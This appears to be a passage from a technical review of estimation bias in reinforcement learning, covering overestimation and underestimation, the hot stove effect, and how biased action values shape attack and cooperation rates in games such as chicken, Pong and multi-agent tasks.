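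Underestimation can also reinforce itself. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studied a problem with two states and a discount factor of 0.99. In the first state, the agent can stay and receive 1.1, or move to the second and receive 1. In the second, it receives 1 per step forever, which is worth 100. Staying in the first state forever is worth 110, so leaving is a mistake. The researchers added a random error between −1 and 1 to each new estimate to represent the imprecise training of a neural network.

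Suppose the agent currently values the first state at 100.16. The target for staying is 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, and the target for leaving is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The gap of 0.26 is small compared with the errors, so the first estimator gives staying the higher value only 62 percent of the time. The second estimator's value for whichever action the first one ranks higher then averages 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100 = 100.16. This is the value the agent started with, so on average further updates don't change it.

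The problem has two other such fixed points, at 101.16 and at the correct value of 110. If the updates follow their average, the one at 101.16 is unstable, because a slightly lower value falls toward 100.16 and a slightly higher one rises toward 110. An agent that starts with both states at 0 ends up at 100.16. There, the estimate is accurate for an agent that stays 62 percent of the time. The agent behaves poorly, but comparing its estimates with its rewards would reveal no bias.

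Clipped double Q-learning has several fixed points in a slightly modified version of the problem. Whether ordinary Q-learning can also have several is an open question. Ren and colleagues compare the bad fixed points to saddle points in optimization, where random errors may eventually push the agent out but learning can become much slower. Their partial remedy calculates a second value estimate from past experience and uses it as a lower bound on the target. This improved learning on a range of Atari games.

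### Setting the amount of correction

Because the best amount of correction depends on the task, several methods make it adjustable. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a simple one, a variant of TD3 that mixes the minimum of two critics with their average. Zhu and Rigotti's self-correcting Q-learning needs only one table. When choosing the next action for the target, the agent subtracts β times each action's latest change in value, so an action whose value has just jumped after a lucky reward is less likely to be chosen. They recommend setting β between 2 and 4, or higher if rewards are very noisy.

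*Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (Schmitt-Förster and Sutter, 2024) averages several tables and subtracts a penalty. With tables, the penalty is the same for every action, so it lowers the target without changing which action's value is used. In the four-action example, a penalty of 0.51 would cancel the bias of the pooled estimates when all actions are worth 0, but would make the estimate 0.30 too low when one action is worth 0.5. The penalty must shrink to zero over time for the values to converge to the true ones.

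*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) proposes a method that accounts for the uncertainty of each estimate. It tests whether each action's average reward is significantly lower than the highest average, discards those that are, and averages the remaining estimates. Suppose four actions have estimates of 0.6, 0.5, 0 and −0.4, each with a standard error of 0.5. At a significance level of 10 percent, only the last action is significantly worse than the first, so the result is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.37. At 5 percent, all four remain and the result is 0.18. At 50 percent, only the highest estimate remains, as in ordinary Q-learning.

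Waltz and Okhrin also built a version that adjusts the significance level during training by comparing estimates with the rewards that follow. Earlier statistical work had shown that for various reward distributions no unbiased estimator of the highest true value exists, so no method can eliminate the bias in every case.

Large sets of actions make the choice harder. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a method in which one table nominates its K highest-valued actions and the target uses the other table's highest value among them. With K = 1, this is double Q-learning. If K includes every action, the bias is positive, as in ordinary Q-learning. They tested it on a problem with a single state, a discount factor of 0.95, and rewards that averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 10. The correct value was 0, and the estimates at the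 end of training were:

| Method | 40 actions | 60 actions | 80 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 32.84 | 36.72 | 39.60 |
| Double Q-learning | −40.23 | −48.87 | −53.48 |
| Maxmin with two tables | 8.51 | 10.80 | 12.19 |
| New method, K = 5 | 3.93 | −2.45 | −7.96 |
| New method, K = 6 | 8.12 | 3.46 | −0.62 |

The right K grows with the number of actions, so the method still needs tuning. With neural networks, it scored at least 53 percent higher than the other methods in a simplified version of the Atari game Asterix.

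Double Q-learning's large negative errors are surprising because all the actions are equally good, and van Hasselt's proof implies an error of zero in that case. The proof assumes that the two tables are independent and unbiased, but in this test the agent's choices determined which actions were updated. An action whose value is too high in both tables gets tried again, and its value falls. An action whose value is too high in table A but too low in table B may go untried, so it can remain the best action in A while its value in B stays too low. This may explain the errors, and it fits the roulette result, where every action was updated in every round and double Q-learning did not significantly underestimate.

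### Why accurate values need not make an agent cautious

*Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (Lee and Lee, 2023) describes taking a minimum as a game against a dummy adversary that picks the estimate worst for the agent. This adversary has no influence on the environment and chooses only among the agent's own estimates. Those estimates differ because of noise, so the minimum does not predict what a real opponent will do.

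The minimum also does not directly penalize risky actions. Fujimoto and colleagues expected clipping to favor states with reliable value estimates, and so make updates safer, because the lower of two noisy estimates falls as the noise grows. If the errors are independent, the lower estimate averages 0.28 below the true value when their standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.56 below when it is 1. This reduction depends on the error in the estimates, not the spread of the payoffs. If an agent averages the results of thousands of attacks, its estimates can be precise even though the payoff from each attack varies widely, and the minimum then lowers them very little.

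More accurate values can even make an agent more aggressive. In the chicken game, if the opponent attacks one round in ten, attacking is worth 3.1 and yielding 2.8, so an agent with perfect estimates attacks. Suppose that in a longer game with the same true values, yielding, but not attacking, leads to a state with many nearly equal actions. A Q-learning agent might then overestimate the value of yielding by 0.5 and yield by mistake. Correcting the overestimate would make the agent attack.

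These corrections also don't reveal when an opponent has changed, because both tables reflect its earlier behavior and are out of date in the same way. Reading the value from the second table doesn't help, and taking the lower of the two values removes only the small difference between them. Designers use a different kind of penalty to make an agent avoid actions it has little data on, and this penalty grows as the data get scarcer.

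## Whether rarely tried, risky actions are overvalued or undervalued

An agent has little data on an action it rarely tries, so it may overvalue or undervalue that action. For example, a few lucky attacks may make attacking look better than it is, while a few unlucky ones may make the agent stop attacking, so it never finds out that its estimate is too low. Both errors occur, often among agents trained in the same way, and they have opposite effects on behavior.

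### The argument for overvaluation

The argument that agents overvalue attacks has four premises:

1. An estimate based on few tries is noisier than one based on many.
2. Widely varying payoffs add to the noise.
3. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate tends to take one whose estimate is too high by luck.
4. Attacks are rare, and their payoffs vary widely.

If all four hold, overestimates should concentrate on attacks. Suppose an agent knows that yielding is worth 0. Attacking has an average payoff of −0.2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent estimates its value by averaging the payoffs of its past attacks. After four attacks, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 34 percent of agents estimate the value of attacking above 0. These agents expect an average of +0.33 from an attack that loses 0.2 on average. If two agents learn separately and both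 follow their estimates, both attack about 12 percent of the time.

| Attacks tried | Agents that estimate attacking above 0 | Average estimate among them | Pairs in which both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | +0.73 | 18% |
| 4 | 34% | +0.33 | 12% |
| 16 | 21% | +0.14 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 2% | +0.04 | 0.05% |

These figures assume that every agent makes the stated number of attacks regardless of how the attacks turn out, and that the value of attacking doesn't depend on the opponent. Neither assumption is realistic, and the first matters a great deal.

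The size of the error also depends on how one measures it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments in randomized experiments, distinguishes the maximization bias, which is the gap between the highest estimate and the best true value, from the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its own true value. After four attacks, the maximization bias averages 0.12 over all agents, and the gap for the chosen option averages 0.18. Among the agents that attack, the gap for the chosen option is 0.53.

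### Testing the premises

The first premise, that rarely tried actions have noisier estimates, holds when agents average their payoffs but not when they use a constant learning rate. With a rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, four attacks move the estimate only about a third of the way toward the payoffs, and its standard deviation is 0.17. The standard deviation rises toward 0.23 as attacks accumulate, so the estimate is less noisy when attacks are rare. About 35 percent of agents still rank attacking first after four tries, but they expect only +0.12 from it on average. After 100 attacks, 19 percent have an estimate above 0 at any given time, compared with 2 percent of agents that average their payoffs.

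Experiments support the second premise. In the single-state problem that Li and colleagues used, one existing method's estimates peaked at about 40 when rewards had a standard deviation of 5, and at about 150 when the standard deviation was 20. But they raised the noise for every action at once, so the result doesn't show that overestimates concentrate on the noisiest action. In a game, much of the noise also comes from the opponent. In chicken, against an opponent that attacks 20 percent of the time, the payoff has a standard deviation of 3.6 for attacking and 0.8 for yielding. Against an opponent that always yields, both standard deviations are 0.

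The third premise is true, but it supports less than it seems to. With two actions, more noise only makes the ranking closer to random. If attacking is worse than yielding and the errors are symmetric, no amount of noise can make more than half of the agents prefer attacking. Noise can also make agents undervalue a good attack. If attacking were worth +0.2, 34 percent of agents would estimate it below 0 after four tries and wrongly yield. The premise matters more when there are many ways to attack. With ten kinds of attack, each worth −0.2 and each tried four times, about 99 percent of agents would estimate at least one of them above 0.

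Choosing the highest estimate is an especially poor rule when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) studied a choice among boxes whose hidden rewards all come from the same distribution, but whose estimates have different, known amounts of noise. They proved that picking the highest estimate can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, with or without first subtracting a penalty proportional to the noise. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) also found that always picking the highest value can be unboundedly worse than optimal. Its algorithm subtracts an offset that depends on each option's noise distribution.

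Another remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the average for actions of its kind, with noisier estimates shrunk more. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that a fixed cutoff on raw scores admits too many members of the noisier group, and that shrinking the scores reverses this. Suppose attacks are worth −0.2 on average across situations, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an agent uses these figures to shrink its estimates. If a particular attack is also worth −0.2, 16 percent of such agents would attack after one try and 21 percent after four. Without shrinkage, the figures are 42 and 34 percent. Having less data therefore makes an agent more cautious if it shrinks its estimates and more aggressive if it doesn't. Ordinary Q-learning does not make this adjustment.

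The fourth premise is the weakest. In the stag hunt, cooperation is the action whose payoff varies widely. Attacks also aren't always rare, because an agent whose exploration rate starts at 1 initially tries every action about equally often. After that, the agent's own estimates determine how much more data it collects on each action. An agent that overestimates attacking will attack often, so attacks soon stop being rare and the estimate improves.

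*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) illustrates this correction using a method that gradually replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with the value of the agent's own behavior, as in Sarsa. Noisier rewards caused larger overestimates early in training, but the overestimates promoted exploration, and the values eventually converged to Sarsa's.

### The hot stove effect

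Denrell (2024) explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners tend to retry alternatives they overestimate, which corrects the error, but avoid those they underestimate, so that error persists. Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

In the example above, suppose that after four attacks the 34 percent of agents with estimates above 0 attack another 96 times, while the rest yield from then on. The attackers' estimates fall to −0.18 on average, close to the true value of −0.2. The others' estimates stay at −0.48 on average. The average over all agents is now −0.38, well below the true value, although every agent averaged its payoffs correctly.

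This underestimate is harmless here because attacking is worse than yielding. Now consider agents that never explore. They attack four times and then continue only while their average payoff is above 0. If attacking is worth +0.2, about 60 percent of them eventually give it up for good, by a standard random-walk approximation. If it is worth −0.2, all of them eventually stop. The only lasting mistake these agents make is therefore to give up attacking when it is worthwhile.

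Earlier theory assumed that a learner with a bad impression of an alternative stops trying it. Denrell shows that trying it less often is enough to make learners undervalue it on average. In his example, payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each learner samples two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The mean of the learners' final averages is −0.141, and about 59 percent of learners end up below 0.

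The asymmetry comes from how much the later payoffs dilute the first two. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more with a mean of 0 bring the expected overall average down to 2/12, or 0.17. If they average −1, a single extra payoff brings it only to −2/3. In general, if the learner first takes k samples, then h more after an above-average start or l more after a below-average one, the bias is

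bias = −σ × √k × (h − l) / [ √(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h) ]

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The bias is proportional to σ, so risky actions suffer most. It disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling.

Denrell proves that the average is too low for any payoff distribution, as long as a better first impression always leads to a larger second sample. The result also covers learners that give recent payoffs more weight, as Q-learning with a constant learning rate does. If learners sample more after bad results, the bias is upward, so an agent programmed to investigate its failures would tend to overestimate payoffs.

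Even ideal statistical reasoning doesn't fully remove the effect. Bayesian learners, which weigh new data correctly against prior knowledge, are right on average across all the values an action might have. But when payoffs and the prior are both normally distributed, and learners sample an action more when their impression of it is better, most of them end up with estimates below the prior average, balanced by a minority with high estimates.

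### How choosing and sampling bias estimates in opposite directions

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for procedures that repeatedly decide which option to sample next. If two conditions hold, the expected value of an option's average at any fixed time is never above the option's true mean. First, raising an option's average must never make the procedure less likely to sample it, other things being equal. Second, when the procedure passes over an option, that option's past results must not affect which of the others it samples. With only two options, such as attacking and yielding, the first condition is enough. Epsilon-greedy exploration satisfies both conditions.

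The bias can be large when data are scarce. With two options worth 1.0 and 0.75, and payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, a greedy procedure's averages were 0.29 too low after eight rounds, and an epsilon-greedy procedure's (ε = 0.1) were 0.25 too low. The greedy averages were still 0.20 too low after 1,000 rounds because the procedure had stopped sampling the option it rejected. With epsilon-greedy exploration, the bias nearly disappeared in long runs.

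Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, objected that this result could give practitioners false comfort, because it applies only to an option and a time fixed in advance. They distinguish three ways in which results can influence an estimate:

- If good results make the agent sample an action more often, the bias is negative.
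- If good results make the experiment stop sooner, the bias is positive.
- If good results make the analyst more likely to report that action, the bias is also positive.

Each statement holds when the other two influences are absent. When they act together, the net bias can have either sign.

For a given action, Shin and colleagues derived an exact formula:

bias = −Cov( average payoff, number of tries ) / E[ number of tries ]

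The covariance, Cov, is positive when agents with higher averages also have more tries. In the attack example, where the agents make either 4 or 100 attacks, the formula gives −0.18, the difference between −0.38 and −0.2.

Stopping once an action succeeds has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent tests actions A and B in turn and stops as soon as A succeeds. If A succeeds half the time, its recorded success rate averages 0.69. A developer who stopped training as soon as an agent's attacks succeeded would similarly tend to record an inflated value for attacking, though Shin and colleagues did not study that case.

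The lil'UCB algorithm samples options until it has tried one far more often than the others, then reports that one as the best. Good results influence which options it samples, when it stops and which option it reports, and the reported option's average is always too high in expectation.

Maximization bias and the hot stove effect are therefore compatible. The true value of attacking is −0.2. The average estimate is too high (+0.33) among agents that have just chosen to attack because of a high estimate, but too low (−0.38) among all agents that have ever tried attacking. Nie and colleagues likewise explain that the best-looking option is probably overestimated, but which option looks best varies from run to run.

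### Why epsilon-greedy agents come to prefer safe actions

*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proved that this pessimism can fully determine which action an agent chooses. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have the same average reward, yet the probability that an epsilon-greedy agent takes the safe action approaches 1.

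The theorem covers repeated choices in a single state with fixed payoff distributions, where the agent estimates each action's value by averaging all its past payoffs. The exploration rate must fall to zero, but slowly enough that the agent keeps exploring indefinitely, as it does with a rate of 1/t in round t. The safe action's payoff must be constant and at least as high as every other action's mean payoff, and the other actions' payoffs must be distributed symmetrically around their means.

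The proof tracks the running total of the risky action's payoffs, which starts at 0 and is equally likely to rise or fall each time the agent takes that action. While the total is above 0, the risky action has the higher average, so the agent takes it in almost every round. While the total is below 0, the agent takes the risky action only when it explores, so the total rarely changes. The total is a symmetric random walk, which has only about a 6 percent chance of staying positive for 100 steps. A positive stretch therefore ends after relatively few rounds, but a negative stretch with the same number of steps takes many times more rounds. As exploration fades, the total is below 0 almost all the time.

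A fixed exploration rate weakens the effect but does not remove it. With ε = 0.1, the agent takes the risky action in 95 percent of rounds while the total is positive and in 5 percent while it is negative. Under a continuous approximation of the random walk, the risky action has the higher estimate only about 19 percent of the time in the long run.

In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan found that the preference for safety extended beyond the theorem's conditions, to asymmetric payoffs and, in a weaker form, to cases where no action was completely safe. The preference also lasted a long time when the risky action was slightly better, paying an amount spread evenly between −1 and 1.2 while the safe action always paid 0. The agent eventually comes to prefer the better action because it keeps exploring.

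They propose two corrections. The first divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose the action. When the agent disfavors the risky action, the total then changes rarely but in larger steps, which exactly offsets the slowdown. With two equally good actions, one of them safe, the agent ends up choosing each half the time, provided exploration fades more slowly than 1/√t. Dividing by the full probability would make the estimates unbiased, but in simulations it made agents favor risk, so unbiased estimates don't guarantee neutral behavior.

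The second correction is an optimism bonus, which works with any number of equally good actions. The agent adds ρ × √(log t / N) to each action's average, where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times it has tried the action, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. After 1,000 rounds with ρ = 2, an action tried 10 times gets a bonus of 1.66 and one tried 990 times gets 0.17. The bonus brings the agent back to actions it has neglected. In simulations, ρ = 2 removed most of the preference for safety, while ρ = 0.02 was too small.

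### The hot stove effect in Q-learning agents and neural networks

*Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (Vivanti, 2021) describes an experiment in which agents abandoned a risky action that was clearly better. The safe action always paid 0, while the risky one paid 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5. All 100 Q-learning agents, which had a constant learning rate of 0.05, exploration that faded over time, and starting values meant to represent a fully trained agent, eventually settled on the safe action. When Vivanti added noise to the safe action's rewards, most agents ended up choosing the risky one, because the noise occasionally lowered their estimate of the safe action enough for them to switch back.

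The trap is easy to explain if the agent ignores future rewards. The risky action's estimate fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so it eventually drops below 0 and stays there. But Vivanti's update rule includes future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.95, so the safe action's estimate should shrink toward 0 while the agent keeps choosing it. The agent should then return to the risky action unless the risky action's estimate is below 0, which would take extraordinarily bad luck because its true value is 20. The reported result fits an update that ignores future rewards better, and bootstrapping may well weaken the hot stove effect in repeated games with one state.

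A lower learning rate also makes the trap less likely, as *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, because each estimate then reflects many rewards. With a rate of 0.005 and no future rewards, the risky action's estimate would fluctuate by only about 0.13, so it would almost never fall from 1 to below 0.

Neural networks can show a similar effect. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that agents penalized heavily for early failures became overly conservative and explored less. In one method that limits the total cost of an agent's failures, stricter limits made it harder for the agent to recover from its early experience. Resetting a deep Q-network to overcome its caution led to significantly more failures during training.

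In a game that resembles the stag hunt, the effect made agents less cooperative. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of them Q-learning agents that could redeem their shares or stay invested. Redeeming always paid 1. Staying paid up to 2 if the fund's investment succeeded, but less when many others redeemed, because the fund then had to sell assets at a loss. In one version the investment could fail, leaving those who stayed with nothing. The researchers adjusted the payoffs so that this risk did not change the average return.

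Without the risk of failure, the agents stayed whenever the investment was strong enough. With it, they redeemed far too often, even where staying was the better choice whatever the others did. If the investment succeeds 80 percent of the time and nobody redeems, staying is worth 1.6 on average. The learning rate was 0.1 and the update ignored future rewards, so five failures in a row lower an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. Such a run is rare, but each simulation lasted 500,000 rounds, and a failure simultaneously hits every investor who stayed. Investors run by a language model, which received a written description of the game and compared expected returns, barely reacted to the risk of failure.

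Here the risky action was also the cooperative one, so when agents avoided it, they caused a run on the fund. The learning error that makes agents stop attacking in chicken can also make them stop cooperating when cooperation exposes them to loss. Denrell notes that psychologists have used the hot stove effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

### Which error should dominate in different settings

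No study has compared the two errors for attacks across the settings below, so the predictions are inferences from the mathematics and from experiments on other tasks.

**One-shot decisions.** When agents have only one chance to act, most of those that attack should be ones that overestimated the value of attacking, because they can't correct an estimate before acting on it. Auctions are the closest real case. *Decision System Engineering* cites a review of the winner's curse, the tendency of winning bidders to overpay. The review's examples include the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01. How often agents wrongly attack depends on whether attacking is really the worse choice and on how many kinds of attack they can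 choose from.

When training is short, both errors are large. Agents that overestimate attacking will make a disproportionate share of the attacks, although the average estimate over all agents may already be too low. Short training should produce too many attacks if attacking is really worse than yielding, and too few if it is better.

When an agent learns from a fixed dataset, its estimate of the chosen action's value should usually be too high, because it can't try the action and discover its mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which every policy is equally good, yet a model fitted to the data predicts a gain from the policy that looks best. If an earlier agent collected the data and stopped attacking after bad results, the recorded payoffs of attacks will tend to be too low. This may partly or fully offset the overestimate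 that comes from choosing the action with the highest estimated value.

A neural network assigns a value to every action in every state, including actions the agent has never tried there. These values can be too high or too low, and taking the maximum favors those that are too high, so overestimates should dominate when the dataset is fixed. An agent that can still act in its environment will try the overvalued actions and correct many of the errors. But after one bad clash, the network may also lower the value of attacking in similar states, which discourages attacks the agent has never tried. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the network and the task.

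In long online learning against an opponent that doesn't change, overestimates should fade because the agent keeps acting on them. Underestimates should also fade if the agent keeps exploring, but they can last indefinitely if it stops. This difference is larger when the opponent changes. An agent that still attacks will quickly learn that its opponent has started to fight back, while one that has stopped attacking may never learn that its opponent now yields.

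## Overestimation among competing agents and its link to aggression

When two agents learn together, the true value of an action depends on how both behave, so overestimation is hard to measure. It is easier to measure in zero-sum games, because for any fixed pair of strategies and a shared discount factor, the two agents' true values add up to zero. If their estimates for the same situation are +0.3 and +0.4, the sum is 0.7 too high, regardless of who wins.

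### Two optimistic Pong players

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained two independent deep Q-networks to play Pong against each other. When one network got the ball past the other's paddle, it received +1 and the other received −1. Training lasted 12.5 million steps, and the share of random moves fell from 100 percent to 5 percent over the first million.

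By the end of training, rallies lasted about seven hits, and the networks' estimates followed the game closely, falling for the player the ball was flying toward and rising for the other. But in most situations both estimates were near +0.5, while two equally skilled players should expect about 0. At face value, the two estimates were too high by about 1 in total, which is the reward for winning a point. Tampuu and colleagues attributed this to the known bias of Q-learning and suggested double Q-learning as a remedy.

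They also suspected that the error hindered cooperation. In further runs, they kept the penalty of −1 for missing the ball but lowered the reward for scoring in steps from +1 to −1. When the scoring reward is below +1, two equal players receive a negative average reward per point, so their best strategy is to keep the ball in play or not serve at all.

| Reward for scoring | Average reward per point, equal players | Hits per point | Steps before serving |
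|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 7.2 | 114 |
| +0.75 | −0.125 | 7.6 | 129 |
| +0.5 | −0.25 | 6.9 | 148 |
| +0.25 | −0.375 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | −0.75 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −1 | −1 | 655 | 393 |

With a scoring reward of −1, the agents sometimes stood at the top edge and bounced the ball straight back and forth for a very long time. Tampuu and colleagues guessed, but did not test, that more accurate values would have produced clear cooperation at higher scoring rewards and earlier in training.

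The serving times give the guess some support. Only the player that has just scored can serve, and a player that never chose to serve would still do so by a random move after about 400 steps. With scoring rewards from 0.25 to 0.75, the agents served sooner, starting rallies that lowered the pair's reward on average. This resembles mutual optimism, but the server may have had an advantage. With a scoring reward of 0.5, and ignoring later points, serving is worthwhile for a player that wins more than two-thirds of the points it serves, but the study gives no win rates for servers.

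Some of the apparent overestimation in the zero-sum game may not be an error either. Q-learning values an action as if the agent will make no random moves afterwards, but in training its opponent still chose 5 percent of its moves at random. Suppose a player without random moves would win 60 percent of points against one with them. Ignoring discounting and later points, the correct forecast for each network is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. The two forecasts add up to 0.4 without any bias because each assumes that only the opponent makes random moves. Deep Q-networks also learn from stored experience, some of it against earlier and weaker versions of the opponent, which raises both forecasts a little more.

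This probably can't explain the whole +0.5. By the same simplified calculation, the player without random moves would have to win 75 percent of points, or more with discounting. A random move in Pong lasts one step, and the network can usually correct it at the next. One could test this by freezing both networks, letting one play without random moves against the other making 5 percent of its moves at random, and comparing the rewards with the forecasts.

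### Overestimation in teams of learners

Later studies compared estimates with actual rewards, but mostly in tasks where all the learners share a goal. Ackermann, Osa and colleagues (2019) examined MADDPG in *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics*. MADDPG is an actor-critic method in which each agent acts on its own observations, but its critic also receives the other agents' observations and actions during training. They tested it on Cooperative Navigation, where agents must spread out over several landmarks. They simulated 200 episodes of 100 steps from stored situations and compared the average discounted reward with the critics' estimates. The estimates were too high, especially early in training. Not every training run showed overestimation, but those that did ended with much worse performance.

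Ackermann and colleagues' method, MATD3, uses the lower of two critics' values, as TD3 does for a single agent. Its estimates were too low, but its agents received more reward. The researchers compared only scores in four competitive tasks, each with a team facing a single adversary. MATD3 beat MADDPG in three. It lost in Covert Communication, where a team does well by changing its code before the adversary learns to read it. MATD3 adapted more slowly there because it updates its actors less often. The scores therefore mix the effects of the estimator and the slower updates. A better score also wouldn't mean less aggression. Predators do well by catching prey, so more accurate values could easily lead to more attacks.

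Much larger errors occurred in QMIX, a popular method for teams. QMIX gives each agent its own action values and uses a mixing network to combine them into one value for the team's joint action. In *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021) applied QMIX to a task in which three slow predators learn to surround a faster prey. The joint values grew without limit, and performance collapsed. The prey had learned to escape beforehand, so only the three predators were learning, and their interests did not conflict.

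QMIX already used Double DQN. When Pan and colleagues added clipped double Q-learning, the individual values grew more slowly, but the joint value still exploded because it depended more and more strongly on them. When they penalized that dependence, the individual values grew instead, and combining the two methods also failed. They succeeded by penalizing joint values that differed from the discounted rewards the team had collected, and by replacing the maximum with a weighted average over joint actions close to the best one.

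Yang and colleagues worked out how the mixing network amplifies an error. Suppose the target for the joint value is too high by Δ. One update raises each agent's value in proportion to how strongly the joint value depends on it, and the mixing network then multiplies that rise by the same factor again. To a first approximation, the joint value rises by

2α × Δ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

where α is the learning rate, N is the number of agents, and w₁ is the change in the joint value when agent 1's value rises by one unit. With three agents, α = 0.01 and every w equal to 1, a target that is 1 too high raises the joint value by 0.06. With every w equal to 10, it raises the joint value by 6, far beyond the target itself.

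Their method takes minimums over random subsets of an ensemble, for both individual and joint values, and penalizes large mixing weights. It was the only method in their comparison to learn stably in all three simple chase-and-deception tasks and on all four maps of a noisy version of the video game StarCraft. Its estimates stayed closer to the actual rewards than those of QMIX, whose error kept growing. Removing either the ensemble or the penalty brought the overestimation back on one StarCraft map. The StarCraft opponent was a built-in program that did not learn.

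Teams are prone to large errors partly because they have so many joint actions. Four agents with five actions each have 5⁴ = 625. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, assume that the estimated value of each joint action has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. They prove that the maximization bias is then at most

σ × √(2 × N × ln m)

where m is the number of actions per agent. The bound grows with the square root of the number of agents. With five actions and σ = 0.5, it is 0.90 for one agent and 1.79 for four. The actual bias can be smaller. For one agent with five equally good actions, it is 0.58.

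The bound grows with the square root of the number of agents, N, only if σ stays fixed. If the joint value is a plain sum of individual values with independent errors, each agent picks its own highest estimate and the biases add up, so four agents have four times the bias of one. The sum also has a larger σ, which makes the bound proportional to N too. However, Ackermann and colleagues varied the number of agents and found no significant difference in relative overestimation, so the bias does not always grow with the number of agents.

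QSIM averages the target over joint actions that differ from the best one in a single agent's move, and gives more weight to moves with similar effects. On several StarCraft maps, it overestimated returns less than QMIX did. On one of the hardest, it raised the typical win rate from 38 to 76 percent. All the tasks were cooperative, so the learners shared every reward. An inflated joint value can make such a team play badly, but it gives no member a reason to attack another.

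### What an overvalued attack does in chicken

In the chicken game, by contrast, the agents' interests conflict, and the effect of an error on their behavior is easy to calculate. If the opponent attacks with probability p, the two actions are worth

attacking: 4 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 4 − 9p

yielding: 3 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 3 − 2p

An agent that sometimes attacks and sometimes yields must value both equally, or it would always choose the one it valued more. Setting 4 − 9p equal to 3 − 2p gives p = 1/7. If both agents attack at this rate, they clash in 1/7 × 1/7 = 1/49 of rounds, about 2 percent.

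Now suppose both agents overestimate attacking by δ. The condition becomes 4 − 9p + δ = 3 − 2p, so

p = (1 + δ)/7

When the error δ is 1 point, each agent attacks in 2/7 of rounds, twice as often as with no error. The agents clash in 4/49 of rounds, or about 8 percent, which is four times as often as with no error.

| Error in the value of attacking | Attack rate | Rounds with a clash | Average payoff per agent |
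|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |
| 0 | 14% | 2% | 2.71 |
| +0.5 | 21% | 5% | 2.46 |
| +1 | 29% | 8% | 2.14 |
| +2 | 43% | 18% | 1.29 |

Accurate values do not give the best result here. If both agents underestimate attacking by 1, neither attacks, and each gets 3.

The same error increases attacks more when the penalty for a clash is smaller. In the version of chicken that Leibo and colleagues use, two attackers get 0 each instead of −5, and the formula for the probability of attack becomes p = (1 + δ)/2. Agents with accurate values then attack half the time, and an overestimate of 1 makes both attack in every round.

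When only one agent overestimates the value of attacking, the agent with accurate values attacks more. This happens because each agent's attack rate has to make the other indifferent between attacking and not attacking. If only agent A overestimates attacking by 1, A still attacks in 1/7 of rounds, while B's rate rises to 2/7. The clash rate doubles to about 4 percent.

These figures are for equilibria in which the error persists despite experience and both agents keep mixing their actions. Those conditions fit a large population whose members meet at random better than they fit two agents that meet repeatedly. Such a pair tends to settle into fixed roles, with one attacking and the other yielding, and a moderate error then no longer changes their behavior. The payoff for yielding to a constant attacker is 6 higher than for clashing with it, so an agent would clash only if it overestimated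 attacking by more than 6.

### Learned aggression that incentives can explain

Two deep Q-networks settled into such roles in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025). The agents had to cross a 64-by-64 grid on intersecting paths. Each received a reward for reaching the far side, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. Although their starting positions were symmetric, one learned to go straight to its target and the other to step aside or wait. The agent that happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight.

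Reddi and Vinnicombe attribute this to the payoffs. An agent gets the highest payoff for going straight while the other avoids, a slightly lower one for avoiding, and a far lower one for a collision. Once one agent goes straight and the other avoids, neither gains by changing its behavior alone. The researchers didn't compare the networks' values with actual returns, but accurate values would produce the same result. Overestimation may have helped decide which agent went straight, since an early lucky success would raise one network's values first, but it did not lead to lasting collisions.

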